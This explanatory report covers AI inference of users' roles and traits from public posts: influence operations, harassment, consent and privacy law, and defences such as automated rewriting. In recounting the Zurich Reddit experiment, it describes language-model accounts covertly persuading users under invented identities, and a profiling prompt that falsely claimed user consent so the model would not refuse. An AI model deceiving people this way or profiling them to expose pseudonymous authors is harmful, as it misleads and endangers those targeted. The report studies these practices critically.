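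Goldstein and Brett Benson wrote in 2025 that AI-driven propaganda was already "operational" and "sophisticated". *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) still describes GoLaxy as using profiles to manipulate people through adaptable AI personas. Ohlberg is more cautious in *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), citing research that found GoLaxy's fake accounts to be at an early stage. She says fully autonomous systems in this industry seem to be mostly in testing, with people still running most operations.

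Ohlberg's interpretation fits the evidence better. Some of the documents are pitches, in which a company has reason to exaggerate, yet the company admits in them that creating convincing fake accounts in bulk was still a bottleneck. Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four accounts to GoLaxy. One campaign, which used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, seems to have had little effect.

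GoLaxy isn't alone in collecting profiles. According to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025), OpenAI found that users linked to China had asked for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky. They may have wanted to target people by their characteristics, but this is a guess.

### Harassment

Harassers need less information than phishers, because an insult or a threat doesn't have to pass as a message from a colleague. A role label gives a harasser almost no extra help in targeting a reporter who posts under her own name, since her byline already gives her job and anyone can reply to her.

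Labels could matter more for pseudonymous accounts. If someone abuses the Slack Water account online, its owner can block the sender and log off. But a harasser who used the label to help find the owner's name could then look for a home address, which is easier now that an AI agent can compile a dossier for about $100. If the harasser got the name wrong, the abuse would reach someone else.

Most of the known cases involve methods other than inferring roles from posts. Ohlberg writes that Chinese bot networks have harassed Chinese dissidents. Some of these dissidents are public critics, whom the operators could find without inferring anything from their posts. The doxxing in mainland China described earlier also drew on much more than text. These cases don't show that anyone used a role classifier to choose the victims, or that one made the abuse worse.

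Surveys of journalists and officials can measure how many receive threats, but they are a poor way to detect profiling because victims seldom learn how the sender found them. Even if reporters received far more abuse than other people, the reason could be that more people read their work. To show that software played a part, investigators would need evidence from the harassers, such as their search histories, chatbot conversations or target lists.

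Field experiments have measured how researched profiles affect phishing, although they counted clicks, not stolen passwords or money. Persuasion experiments have measured changes in opinions and donations, but mostly with details that participants supplied. The Zurich experiment on Reddit is an exception because it inferred those details from posts. Nobody has measured the effects of GoLaxy's operations or the approaches to congressional staff, though both are documented. The claim that role labels help harassers is still an inference from what the labels make possible.

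## Does posting in public amount to consent, and what does the law allow?

Someone who posts in public agrees to let strangers read the post, but has not clearly agreed to let them build a profile from it. EU law treats public posts as personal data, so anyone who profiles the people who wrote them needs a legal justification. US law leaves private companies and individuals largely free to do so, and platforms' own rules restrict only some of this profiling.

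### The case for not asking

People who post publicly choose an audience that includes strangers. They could lock their accounts instead, as somewhat more than a tenth of users did in Peddinti and colleagues' Twitter sample. Anyone who reads Slack Water's post about copy due at six is free to conclude that a reporter wrote it, and it would be strange to forbid software from drawing the same conclusion.

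Asking permission would also ruin some of the most useful research. The Russian operators of "Kansas City Daily News" would almost certainly have refused to be studied, and a study that included only willing accounts would mostly describe honest people. Huang and Carley call role identification "foundational for disinformation research", partly because it helps to establish who is influencing whom. The same reasoning applies to powerful people. If ministers could opt out, nobody could measure how often they spread false claims.

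Asking for consent is impractical when a study covers many accounts, and can itself be intrusive. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about teenagers' use of AI companions, did not seek consent. Doing so would have meant contacting many people, including minors, about sensitive things they had written. A teenager might well find such a message from a stranger more upsetting than having their posts analyzed without their knowledge.

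All this supports research that reports totals. It does much less for a hospital that wants a list of nurses who complain.

### What did the author agree to?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, holds that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it elsewhere can violate privacy even if it was never secret. To judge a flow of information, she asks who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a nurse may post about an exhausting night shift to get sympathy from other nurses. If her managers receive the same post in a report on staff attitudes, the recipient and the terms have changed.

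This theory works best where the norms are clear, as in a hospital ward, which has settled rules about who may hear what. Twitter has never had such settled rules, and reporters, advertisers and researchers have read it since its early years, so someone could argue that wide reuse is the norm there. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether a new use serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it, but people who disagree about profiling will probably disagree about that too.

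The context of a post can also change over time. *Privacy in Public?* (2023), an essay on research ethics, points out that posts are permanent and searchable, so people can reinterpret them later, in a different context. For example, a joke about the council may be harmless when posted but count against its author if they later apply for a job there.

Another objection concerns aggregation. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that combining scattered facts can harm someone even if each fact is trivial, because the combination reveals things the person did not expect to disclose. Slack Water's three posts each give away little, but together they point to one newsroom. A friend who has followed the account for years may know just as much, but that knowledge stays with one person, whereas strangers can search or buy a database.

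The strongest objection to treating public posting as consent is that an inference is new information. The nurse published a complaint about her back and a photo caption about a night bus, but not the conclusion "nurse, about 40, at the county hospital, probably unhappy enough to leave". Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology law, argued in 2019 that people need a right to reasonable inferences, because data protection law gives them more control over the data they supply than over the conclusions others draw from it.

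A defender of profiling could argue that everyone draws inferences, and that a right against them would be a right to control other people's thoughts. This is a good argument against banning inference, but a weaker one against limits on storing and selling the results. It also fails when the inference is wrong. If software labels the nurse a doctor, the label is false, so she can't have consented to it by publishing a fact about herself.

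*What Parents Can See* describes a plan to release the identifiers of the posts studied, so that others could retrieve the posts, but not the labels a language model had assigned to them. The stated reason was that labels about emotional disclosures would make it easier to profile individual teenagers.

### An official, a reporter and a nurse

A mayor who posts about her work under her own name has sought public power, and voters have good reason to compare her posts with her decisions, even if she dislikes it. Labeling her account "government official" reveals nothing new, because her bio already gives her office. The objections have little force until someone uses her posts for a purpose unrelated to that office, such as working out where her children go to school.

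Slack Water's owner is a harder case. Local reporters influence what a town knows about its council, and readers might reasonably want to know if the person who covers the council also mocks it under a pseudonym. But the owner signs articles with a legal name and uses the pseudonym to post about tides, to keep the two apart. A researcher counting how many reporters share a false story needs the label "news reporter" and can delete the account's name afterwards. A councillor who wants to know who mocked the vote needs the owner's name. Both would use the same public posts, so the posts being public cannot make one use more acceptable than the other.

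The pseudonymous nurse has little power and a lot to lose. A health researcher could learn about understaffing from her posts and those of 500 other nurses without identifying any of them. Her employer could use the same posts to identify and discipline her. The public interest in research supports the researcher's use but gives the employer almost no justification. But if she used her profession to sell a fake cure, patients would have an interest in knowing whether she was really a nurse, and the nursing regulator would have a good reason to learn her name.

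Casey Fiesler, who studies research ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, writes in How We Get To Next's *Together in Public* that some researchers care only about whether data is public. She argues that this shouldn't be the only consideration.

### What users say about research on their tweets

Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published the best-known survey on the subject in 2018, questioning 268 Twitter users with an average age of 32 (CU Boulder, 2018). The University of Kentucky reported that most did not know researchers often study tweets, sometimes including deleted ones, and that most thought researchers should ask for permission. Almost half wrongly believed that researchers weren't allowed to use public tweets without permission. People who don't know about a practice can't have agreed to it in any ordinary sense, even if they accepted terms of service that mention it.

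The answers also depended on who was doing the research, what it was about and how the researchers would publish it. This fits Nissenbaum's theory better than it fits a general right to be asked. In 2021, Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton found something similar when they asked American Facebook users to judge imaginary studies. The users' comfort depended on the researchers' field, the type of content, the purpose of the study and whether people knew about the data collection.

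People seem to mind publication more than analysis. *Data journalism and the ethics of publishing Twitter data* describes a 2017 survey by the Social Data Science Lab, a British research group, in which 80% of respondents expected to be asked for consent before their posts appeared in a publication, and 90% wanted anonymity if they weren't asked. In *Users' Views of Ethics in Social Media Research*, Williams, Burnap and colleagues (2017) concluded that researchers should assess the likely harm before publishing users' posts.

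These surveys are a weak guide to opinion in 2026. The 2018 sample was small and came from an online marketplace for paid tasks. All of the surveys covered research, not police, employers or advertisers, and none covered how people feel about a language model guessing their job for a few cents. They do show that many users did not understand what they had supposedly consented to.

### The Zurich experiment

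These questions arose in practice when researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a secret experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used more than 30 accounts to post replies written by language models, without saying that AI had written them.

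According to the researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), software first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three groups. In the generic group, the models read only the post. In the "community aligned" group, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the replies. In the personalised group, another language model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the models used these inferences to write a reply.

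For every post, the models drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content. An account then posted it after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, presumably so that a fast reply wouldn't look suspicious.

The profiling prompt resembled the one in Staab and colleagues' tests. It described the model as an expert investigator, suggested clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of college or retirement, and allowed the answer "unknown". The prompt also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers evidently thought the model might refuse to profile people without their consent.

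The table shows how often each kind of reply earned a delta.

| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Profiling improved the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, a difference of two posts if the three groups were about the same size. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about seven points worse to nine points better, so the most intrusive part of the experiment had no detectable benefit. The researchers give no accuracy figure for the inferred attributes, and wrong guesses may have offset gains from correct ones.

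The advantage over human commenters is much larger, but the comparison is less reliable. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to humans, and they dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had replied to because those posts later disappeared. A delta also doesn't show whether someone still held the new opinion a week later.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the use of identity in an archive of 1,532 AI comments, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. They found that 46% of the comments referred to traits such as race, politics or age, and 43% claimed an identity in the first person. The 46% includes general mentions of groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so it doesn't measure how often the models used an inferred profile. The archive also doesn't show which comments came from the personalised group.

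Some of the invented identities caused more anger than the profiling. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

### The complaint and its outcome

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the ban on AI comments but said the topic's importance made it "crucial to conduct a study of this kind". They argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They also considered the setting ethical because people on the forum ask others to challenge their views.

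That last argument has some merit, since members had invited persuasion. But the forum's rules excluded bots, and members had not invited strangers to search their post histories for their ethnicity. *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, in The Decoder, reports that the moderators called the personalisation invasive and said the researchers had added it without further ethical review. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to provide data for research, but that this study crossed a line by manipulating members instead of just observing them.

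The university's ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning but told the moderators that blocking publication would be disproportionate, because the project yielded "important insights" and the risks were minimal. Soon afterwards, however, the university announced that the researchers had decided not to publish. It told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" in advance. The committee's advice, which was not binding, was that the researchers should justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules.

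It is unclear who was responsible for the Reddit experiment. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. But the researchers wrote in their summary that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the apparent profiling of Reddit users. When she spoke to Swissinfo, she had not opened a formal investigation, partly because she didn't know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

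Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send "formal legal demands". Its chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers later apologized in full, and the university promised a stricter review process that would involve online communities before experiments begin.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research also called the experiment unethical, but its statement, *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, defends experiments that respect the people involved. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) undermines the claim that researchers can't study hidden persuasion if they ask for consent. Participants learned at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and the researchers set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations. One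 drawback of asking is that people who know they are in a study may be more guarded, which could partly explain the small effect.

### Public posts in EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Making a post public doesn't remove this protection. The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor the behaviour of people inside it. A separate directive covers the police.

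The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their interests, behaviour or performance at work. Simply sorting people by a known fact such as age may not count as profiling. Using a role classifier almost certainly counts, because it predicts a fact the person may not have stated.

Profiling is lawful only if it has a legal basis. Consent is one, but profilers rarely ask for it, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests". This requires a legitimate aim, data that is necessary to achieve it, and a judgement that the aim outweighs the interests of the people concerned. A researcher who studies how false stories spread has a reasonable chance of meeting these requirements, while a harasser has none. The profiler must normally also inform the people being profiled and let them object.

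Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which includes political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Occupation is not included, so the labels "news reporter" and "nurse" are not sensitive in themselves. But the "religion" category in Gligorić and colleagues' classifier could reveal someone's beliefs, and a label such as "union organiser" would almost certainly reveal union membership.

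Inferred traits can count as sensitive too. In case C-184/20, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online, including the name of a spouse or partner. In August 2022 it ruled that publishing the name amounted to processing sensitive data, because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.

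Taken to its limit, this reasoning would make almost every social media account sensitive, because someone could deduce something about politics or health from most of them. Lawyers disagree about how far it should extend. Software built to guess people's politics is a clear case, because its purpose is to produce sensitive data.

The GDPR allows the processing of sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice reads this narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that users must have made a clear choice to let an unlimited number of people see the data. In 2024 it added that mentioning one's sexual orientation at a public event does not allow a platform to use other data about that orientation for advertising.

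A mayor who names her political party in her bio has manifestly made it public. If a nurse complains about hospital funding in public posts, she has not made public the political opinion that software infers from how she complains. Anyone who wants to store that inference would need another exception, such as her explicit consent or a law that permits this kind of research.

An organisation that buys the analysis from someone else still has the duty. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the European Commission had unlawfully targeted political adverts on X. The privacy group noyb, which filed the complaint, says the supervisor held the Commission fully liable even though the adverts ran on another company's platform. The supervisor issued only a reprimand because the Commission had stopped the practice.

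### The EU DisinfoLab case

One case applied these rules to labelling Twitter users by their politics. In July 2018, the newspaper *Le Monde* broke a scandal about Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president, and many people posted about it on Twitter. EU DisinfoLab, a small Belgian non-profit that fights disinformation, examined whether a few very active accounts were inflating the debate. Nicolas Vanderbiest, one of its founders, did much of the analysis.

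The study used data about 55,000 users and sorted more than 3,300 accounts into four political groups, including one around the left-wing party La France insoumise and one of media and supporters of the president's party. It also looked for accounts close to the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik. The groups were communities with links between them, so the profiling did not rely only on the content of posts. According to the description of one group, those links caused some false positives.

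Critics attacked the study before it came out. Vanderbiest and EU DisinfoLab responded by posting the raw data online on 5 and 7 August 2018 so that others could check it. The files contained political labels and account names, some of which were people's real names. Some files also included bios in which users mentioned their religion or sexual orientation. More than 240 people complained, most of them to the French regulator, the CNIL.

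The Belgian regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, led the investigation because the organisation was in Belgium. Its ruling, *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), treats the study and the release of the files separately.

The regulator was fairly lenient about the study. EU law lets countries relax data protection rules for journalism, and the regulator accepted that EU DisinfoLab could rely on this even though it was not a news organisation. EU DisinfoLab therefore did not have to warn 55,000 people in advance, as doing so could have jeopardised the study. But it still needed to assess the privacy risks beforehand and keep the data secure, and it had done neither properly.

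EU DisinfoLab also claimed the exemption for scientific research, which can remove the duty to inform each person if informing them all would take disproportionate effort. The regulator rejected this claim because the exemption requires safeguards, and the organisation had no record of its data processing and no public privacy policy explaining its methods. Press interviews announcing the study were not enough to meet this requirement.

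The regulator was much stricter about the files. It agreed that answering critics and letting others check the research were legitimate aims. But publishing everything was unnecessary, because EU DisinfoLab could have replaced the account names with codes and given access only to researchers and accredited journalists. The journalism exemption did not justify publication either, because it requires weighing the public interest against the privacy of each person named, and nobody could have done that for so many people in the short time before publication.

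EU DisinfoLab argued that Twitter told users in its terms that their posts were public and mentioned research in its privacy policy. The regulator replied that users could not have predicted that a stranger would label them "Russophile". People who declared a political allegiance could expect comments on it, but someone who mentioned being gay in a bio could not expect that bio to circulate in a file about a political scandal.

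The organisation also claimed that the data was already pseudonymous because users choose their own Twitter names. The regulator rejected this too, since the organisation had not checked whether others could identify the people behind the names. This is probably the most useful part of the ruling for the pseudonymous nurse, because it means a profiler cannot assume that using a chosen name removes her legal protection.

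The Belgian regulator first proposed only a warning and a reprimand. The CNIL objected and asked for a fine, citing the number of complaints and the sensitivity of the data. The Belgian regulator ultimately reprimanded both defendants and fined EU DisinfoLab €2,700 and Vanderbiest €1,200. It took into account that the GDPR was new, that the defendants had apologised and destroyed the data, and that they were a small organisation and a private individual. But copies of the files were still circulating online more than three years later.

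The ruling does not forbid researchers to label accounts by politics without consent. It allowed the study to rely on a journalism exemption, but Belgium has since tightened that exemption by requiring those who use it to follow journalistic ethics rules. The ruling also came about six months before the Court of Justice's judgment on inferred data, so a similar study today could face harder questions about whether it may process inferred political opinions at all.

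### The AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of profiling more than the inference of a role from text. It bans systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort people by politics, religion or sexual orientation. A classifier that does the same sorting from the text of posts falls outside that ban, because text is not biometric data.

Other bans in the act could apply to text. They cover some kinds of social scoring, predicting solely from profiling that someone will commit a crime, and manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Labelling Slack Water a news reporter does none of these things.

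The act also defines high-risk uses, including filtering job applicants, some police profiling and assessing visa applications. An employer that ran a role classifier on applicants' accounts to reject some of them would have duties such as keeping records and ensuring human oversight. A marketing company that ran the same software on the same accounts would not have those duties, and its main legal constraint would still be the GDPR.

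In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing both laws through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package aims to simplify EU digital regulation, according to *Tech / Data* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm DWF. It would delay the duties for these high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. A leaked draft would also have limited the special protection of sensitive data to data that reveals a trait directly. That would have undone much of the ruling on inferred traits, but the Commission left it out of the published proposal.

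The proposal would, however, affect pseudonymous accounts, because information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify the person. A company could then argue that the nurse's account is outside the GDPR because it doesn't know who she is. That argument would be hard to defend if an AI agent could name her for a few dollars, as Lermen and colleagues' agent did for two-thirds of the Hacker News users in their test.

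The changes to the AI Act and the GDPR are in separate bills, and each needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Anyone relying on either bill in December 2026 should check whether it has become law and in what form.

### Practical obscurity and the mosaic theory in US courts

The United States has no equivalent of the GDPR, but its courts have long recognised that a compilation can reveal more than its parts. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for a man's criminal record under the Freedom of Information Act. Although the entries came from public court files around the country, the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold the record because scattered files gave the man a "practical obscurity" that a single summary would destroy.

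This is the same idea as the aggregation objection. The ruling lets a government agency refuse to release a file, but it doesn't stop a company or a stranger from compiling one.

The mosaic theory applies similar reasoning to police searches. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to track a suspect's car by GPS for four weeks. Anyone could have seen each journey, but nobody would have watched them all, and together they revealed the man's way of life. The Supreme Court upheld the result in *United States v. Jones* (2012) on the narrower ground that police had physically attached the tracker to the car, although five justices expressed concern about long-term monitoring. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a week or more of phone location records.

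A lawyer could plausibly argue that an AI agent reading ten years of someone's posts creates a similar mosaic, but this argument has little support so far. People choose to write posts, whereas they can't carry a phone without leaving location records. Courts have generally found that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in posts that anyone can read.

The Privacy Act of 1974 further limits federal agencies by forbidding them to keep records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their free-speech rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is relevant to authorised law enforcement. The law enforcement exception is broad, and officials who collect posts critical of their agency are likely to invoke it.

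### State privacy laws and free speech

Around twenty states have general privacy laws, which typically exempt public information. California's law, for example, does not cover information that a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. Slack Water's posts probably fall under this exemption.

California's privacy law may cover inferences drawn from public posts, even if it doesn't cover the posts themselves. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that inferences a business uses to build a profile are personal information that consumers can ask to see, even if the business drew them from public sources. Under this interpretation, a data company could ignore the nurse's request for copies of her own posts but would have to tell her that it had labelled her a nurse. Courts don't have to follow the opinion. The law also applies only to businesses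 above a certain size, so it would not help her against her neighbour, a university or the police.

Free-speech law makes stronger privacy protections difficult. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. The court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A ban on inferring occupations from public posts would face the same objection, and it would also restrict journalists investigating who runs an influential account.

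But the Constitution allows some limits. In 2021 an Illinois court refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Clearview AI, which had built a face-recognition database from public photos. The court accepted that the company's work involved speech, but found that the state could still require consent before a company turned people's faces into biometric identifiers. A similar law for text would have to define what it restricts, which is harder because any reader can guess someone's job from their posts, while a faceprint is easier to define.

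### Platform rules

Platforms sometimes forbid uses of posts that the law allows. X's developer policy has long barred users of its data service from inferring or storing sensitive traits about individuals, such as health, political affiliation, religion or sexual orientation, although it permits aggregate analysis that identifies nobody. Occupation is not on its list, so the policy doesn't clearly forbid labelling accounts as reporters. It forbids using the data for surveillance, which includes tracking users and monitoring protests. Reddit's public content policy, introduced in 2024, bars its data partners from identifying individual users and from using posts for background checks or government surveillance.

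Platforms have enforced such rules at least occasionally. In 2016 Twitter cut off Geofeedia, which had marketed its monitoring service to police forces, after the ACLU publicised the service's use against protesters. Facebook also restricted Geofeedia's access, and in 2017 it explicitly banned developers from using its data for surveillance tools.

These rules mostly bind people who have an agreement with the platform. The platform would probably never notice someone who copies 50 posts into a chatbot, so the rules are of little use there. In 2024 a US federal court ruled that Meta's terms did not prohibit the company Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out. In an earlier case between LinkedIn and the analytics company hiQ, however, an appeals court found that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the federal anti-hacking law, but a lower court later ruled that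 hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

Strict platform terms can also obstruct the research that is the best argument for analysing posts without consent. EU law requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data to study risks such as disinformation. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly because X's terms prohibited these researchers from collecting that data themselves.

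## What protects people from being profiled?

No current protection reliably stops someone from profiling an account whose posts they can read. One of the best-tested defences, software that edits a post before its author publishes it, roughly halves the number of personal facts a language model guesses correctly. Platforms and AI companies can make profiling slower or more expensive, but their measures work better against someone collecting posts from millions of accounts than against someone who copies fifty posts into a chatbot.

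### Can people see what their posts reveal?

People can't fix a revealing post unless they notice what it reveals. In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) tested whether 240 adults in the United States could notice this. Each participant read four short comments and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, location and occupation. The researchers had chosen comments that each gave away one attribute, but did not tell participants this.

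Participants spotted the right attribute 48% of the time on average. Random answers would have been right 40% of the time, because two of the five possible ratings counted as a yes. In the longer version of the paper (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025), participants spotted location 67% of the time but occupation only 21%, about half the rate of random guessing. When a comment revealed the writer's job, they most often thought it revealed the writer's age. Slack Water's owner might similarly see "copy due at six" as a complaint about a long day.

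The researchers then told participants which attribute each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that attribute. They gave ChatGPT the same task and compared both sets of rewrites with those of Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details such as names and replaces them with placeholders or more general words.

| Who rewrote the comment | Rewrites that blocked the guess |
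|---|---|
| Participants | 27.6% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24.0% |
| Rescriber, using general words | 12.0% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Across all comments, its success rates were about 19% and 9%. Its developers built it to remove explicitly stated details, so the test mainly shows that removing them does little to prevent inference.

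A rewrite fails if it keeps the clue in different words. One comment, apparently by a taxi driver, mentioned "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still guessed the job. ChatGPT successfully hid the job by removing any mention of driving. But it failed on a comment about the ghost of an executed monarch in a Munich palace, because it only replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace", and few famous palaces have such a ghost. A participant's rewrite, which described an executed man at a "local ghost story spot", succeeded.

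Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the participants' rewrites to see which strategies worked. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but blocked the guess in only 27 of 74 cases. Deleting the clue worked in 26 of 41, replacing it with something more general in 16 of 24, and making the statement ambiguous in 10 of 14. The researchers had picked similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so these rates are useful only for comparing strategies.

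The success rate would probably be lower than 28% in everyday posting, because nobody tells a real author which attribute to hide. But language models wrote the comments in the study, so participants were protecting an invented person's privacy and may not have tried as hard as they would to protect their own.

### Deleting posts, locking accounts and keeping them apart

Deleting a post protects its author from people who collect posts later, but it doesn't remove copies already saved in screenshots, archives and datasets. "Information on the internet is there forever," Daniel Paleka told The Verge in an interview reproduced in *Ai agents unmask anonymous online accounts*. Deletion also can't remove a post from a language model that has already trained on it, and some models can recognise a person's new writing from older writing in their training data.

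People who delete selectively will probably start with posts that state a personal fact outright. This isn't enough, since Khan and colleagues' system could still usually infer age and sex without such comments. Deleting everything would be safer, but they would lose the whole account.

Locking an account hides its posts from everyone except approved followers. Alsarkal, Zhang and Xu (2019), in *Protecting Privacy on Social Media*, studied 2,608 locked Twitter accounts in the United States and found that other people's public tweets still revealed the owners' personal information, including birthdays and home addresses. Anyone could read a public user's reply to a locked account's tweet, even though the tweet itself was hidden.

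Friends became more careful after an owner locked an account. They mentioned the person less in their own tweets and stated facts such as location much less often. But their replies to the owner's tweets revealed about as much as before, and so did indirect clues, such as a "happy birthday" message that gives away a date. The researchers looked at identifying details such as name, age and address, and sometimes used the time or location attached to a tweet. They did not study occupation, but friends could easily reveal that too. If Slack Water's owner locked the account and a friend publicly replied "Great front page today!", the reply would point to a newspaper.

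Locking also costs the owner an audience. A reporter who uses an account to find sources can't hide it from strangers.

Keeping separate accounts for separate subjects limits what anyone can learn from any one account. This works only while the accounts have little in common, as Lermen and colleagues' test on film fans showed. Usernames can also link accounts, including ones the owner no longer uses.

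### Software that edits a post first

Automatic rewriting uses a language model to find the clues that people overlook. The basic method is a loop:

1. A model playing the attacker reads the draft, guesses an attribute such as occupation, and explains which words led to the guess.
2. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, edits those words and tries to keep the meaning.
3. The attacker reads the edited draft and guesses again.
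4. The loop repeats until the guess fails or the software reaches a set number of rounds.

For Slack Water's tweet, the attacker might guess "reporter" and point to "copy due at six". The editor could change the phrase to "work due at six". If the attacker still guessed "reporter" because of the five hours in the chamber, the editor could replace that with a long meeting.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a more precise version called TRACE. It gives the editor the attacker's step-by-step reasoning and a list of the most revealing words. To make the list, the software measures how much attention a small model, Llama 2, gives to each word of the post just before the model answers a question about the author.

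The next table shows the percentage of attributes that five models guessed correctly from invented social media profiles. GPT-4o did the editing. The "earlier loop" is a 2025 method by Staab and colleagues that lacks TRACE's two additions.

| Model making the guess | Original text | After the earlier loop | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 44.9 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 54.5 | 35.3 | 30.7 |
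| GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | 36.8 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.6 | 41.9 | 33.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.5 | 43.9 | 34.7 |

TRACE cut each model's correct guesses by about half. Its advantage over the earlier loop is less certain, because on a second set of invented comments GPT-4o guessed slightly more attributes correctly after TRACE (26.7%) than after the earlier loop (25.7%).

The protection looks weaker if the attacker can make several guesses. In another test, GPT-3.5's first guess was right for 26.9% of attributes after TRACE, but one of its three best guesses was right for 56.4%. Part of that increase means little, because three guesses cover every possibility for an attribute with two possible answers, such as sex. But someone searching for a pseudonymous account's owner could check three towns or three jobs almost as easily as one.

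### How much meaning does rewriting lose?

A language model scored the edited texts on whether they were readable, kept the original meaning and avoided invented content. With GPT-4o as the editor, TRACE scored 86.7 out of 100 and the earlier loop 88.3. With the weaker GPT-3.5, TRACE scored 80.8 and the earlier loop 91.7, so some of TRACE's protection came from heavier editing.

An average score hides the posts that are mainly about the identifying clue. Slack Water's owner would lose little by changing "copy" to "work". But an editor who removed the byline, the lifeboat station and the date from the tweet marking ten years since "my first byline" would remove everything the tweet was written to celebrate.

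Rewriting also protects authors less as they post more. If it leaves a usable clue to the author's job in only 1% of posts, and these failures are independent, the chance that at least one clue remains after 500 posts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Rewriting also requires the author to send the unedited post to whoever runs the model, unless the author runs one on their own computer.

### Does it hide an occupation, even from a stronger model?

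Yan and colleagues report separate results for occupation, but only with Llama 2 (13B), a weak model from 2023, as the attacker. Its accuracy fell from 51.1% to 17.0%, which fits a test of just 47 texts with correct guesses falling from 24 to 8. Location was easier to hide, with accuracy falling from 73.6% to 6.9%. Accuracy on sex fell from 79.3% to 52.8%, close to chance.

Neither this test nor Wang and Feamster's covered role labels such as "news reporter" or "government official". Rewriting would probably weaken a classifier like Huang and Carley's, which relies mostly on word choice. But a reporter's habit of writing about council votes might still show across many tweets, even after the editor has removed every mention of copy.

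Stronger models guessed more attributes correctly from the same edited text, with Gemini 2.5 Pro getting 34.7% right and Llama 2 (7B) 24.6%. The stronger models had also done better on the original text, so they did not undo the protection in this test. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the best models, which could probably use clues it missed.

Better models also improve the editing. Gemini's accuracy on text edited with TRACE fell from 41.8% to 34.7% when GPT-4o replaced GPT-3.5 as the editor. But an author usually edits a post only once, with a model available at the time, and an attacker can analyze it years later with a much better one.

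### Text that makes a model refuse

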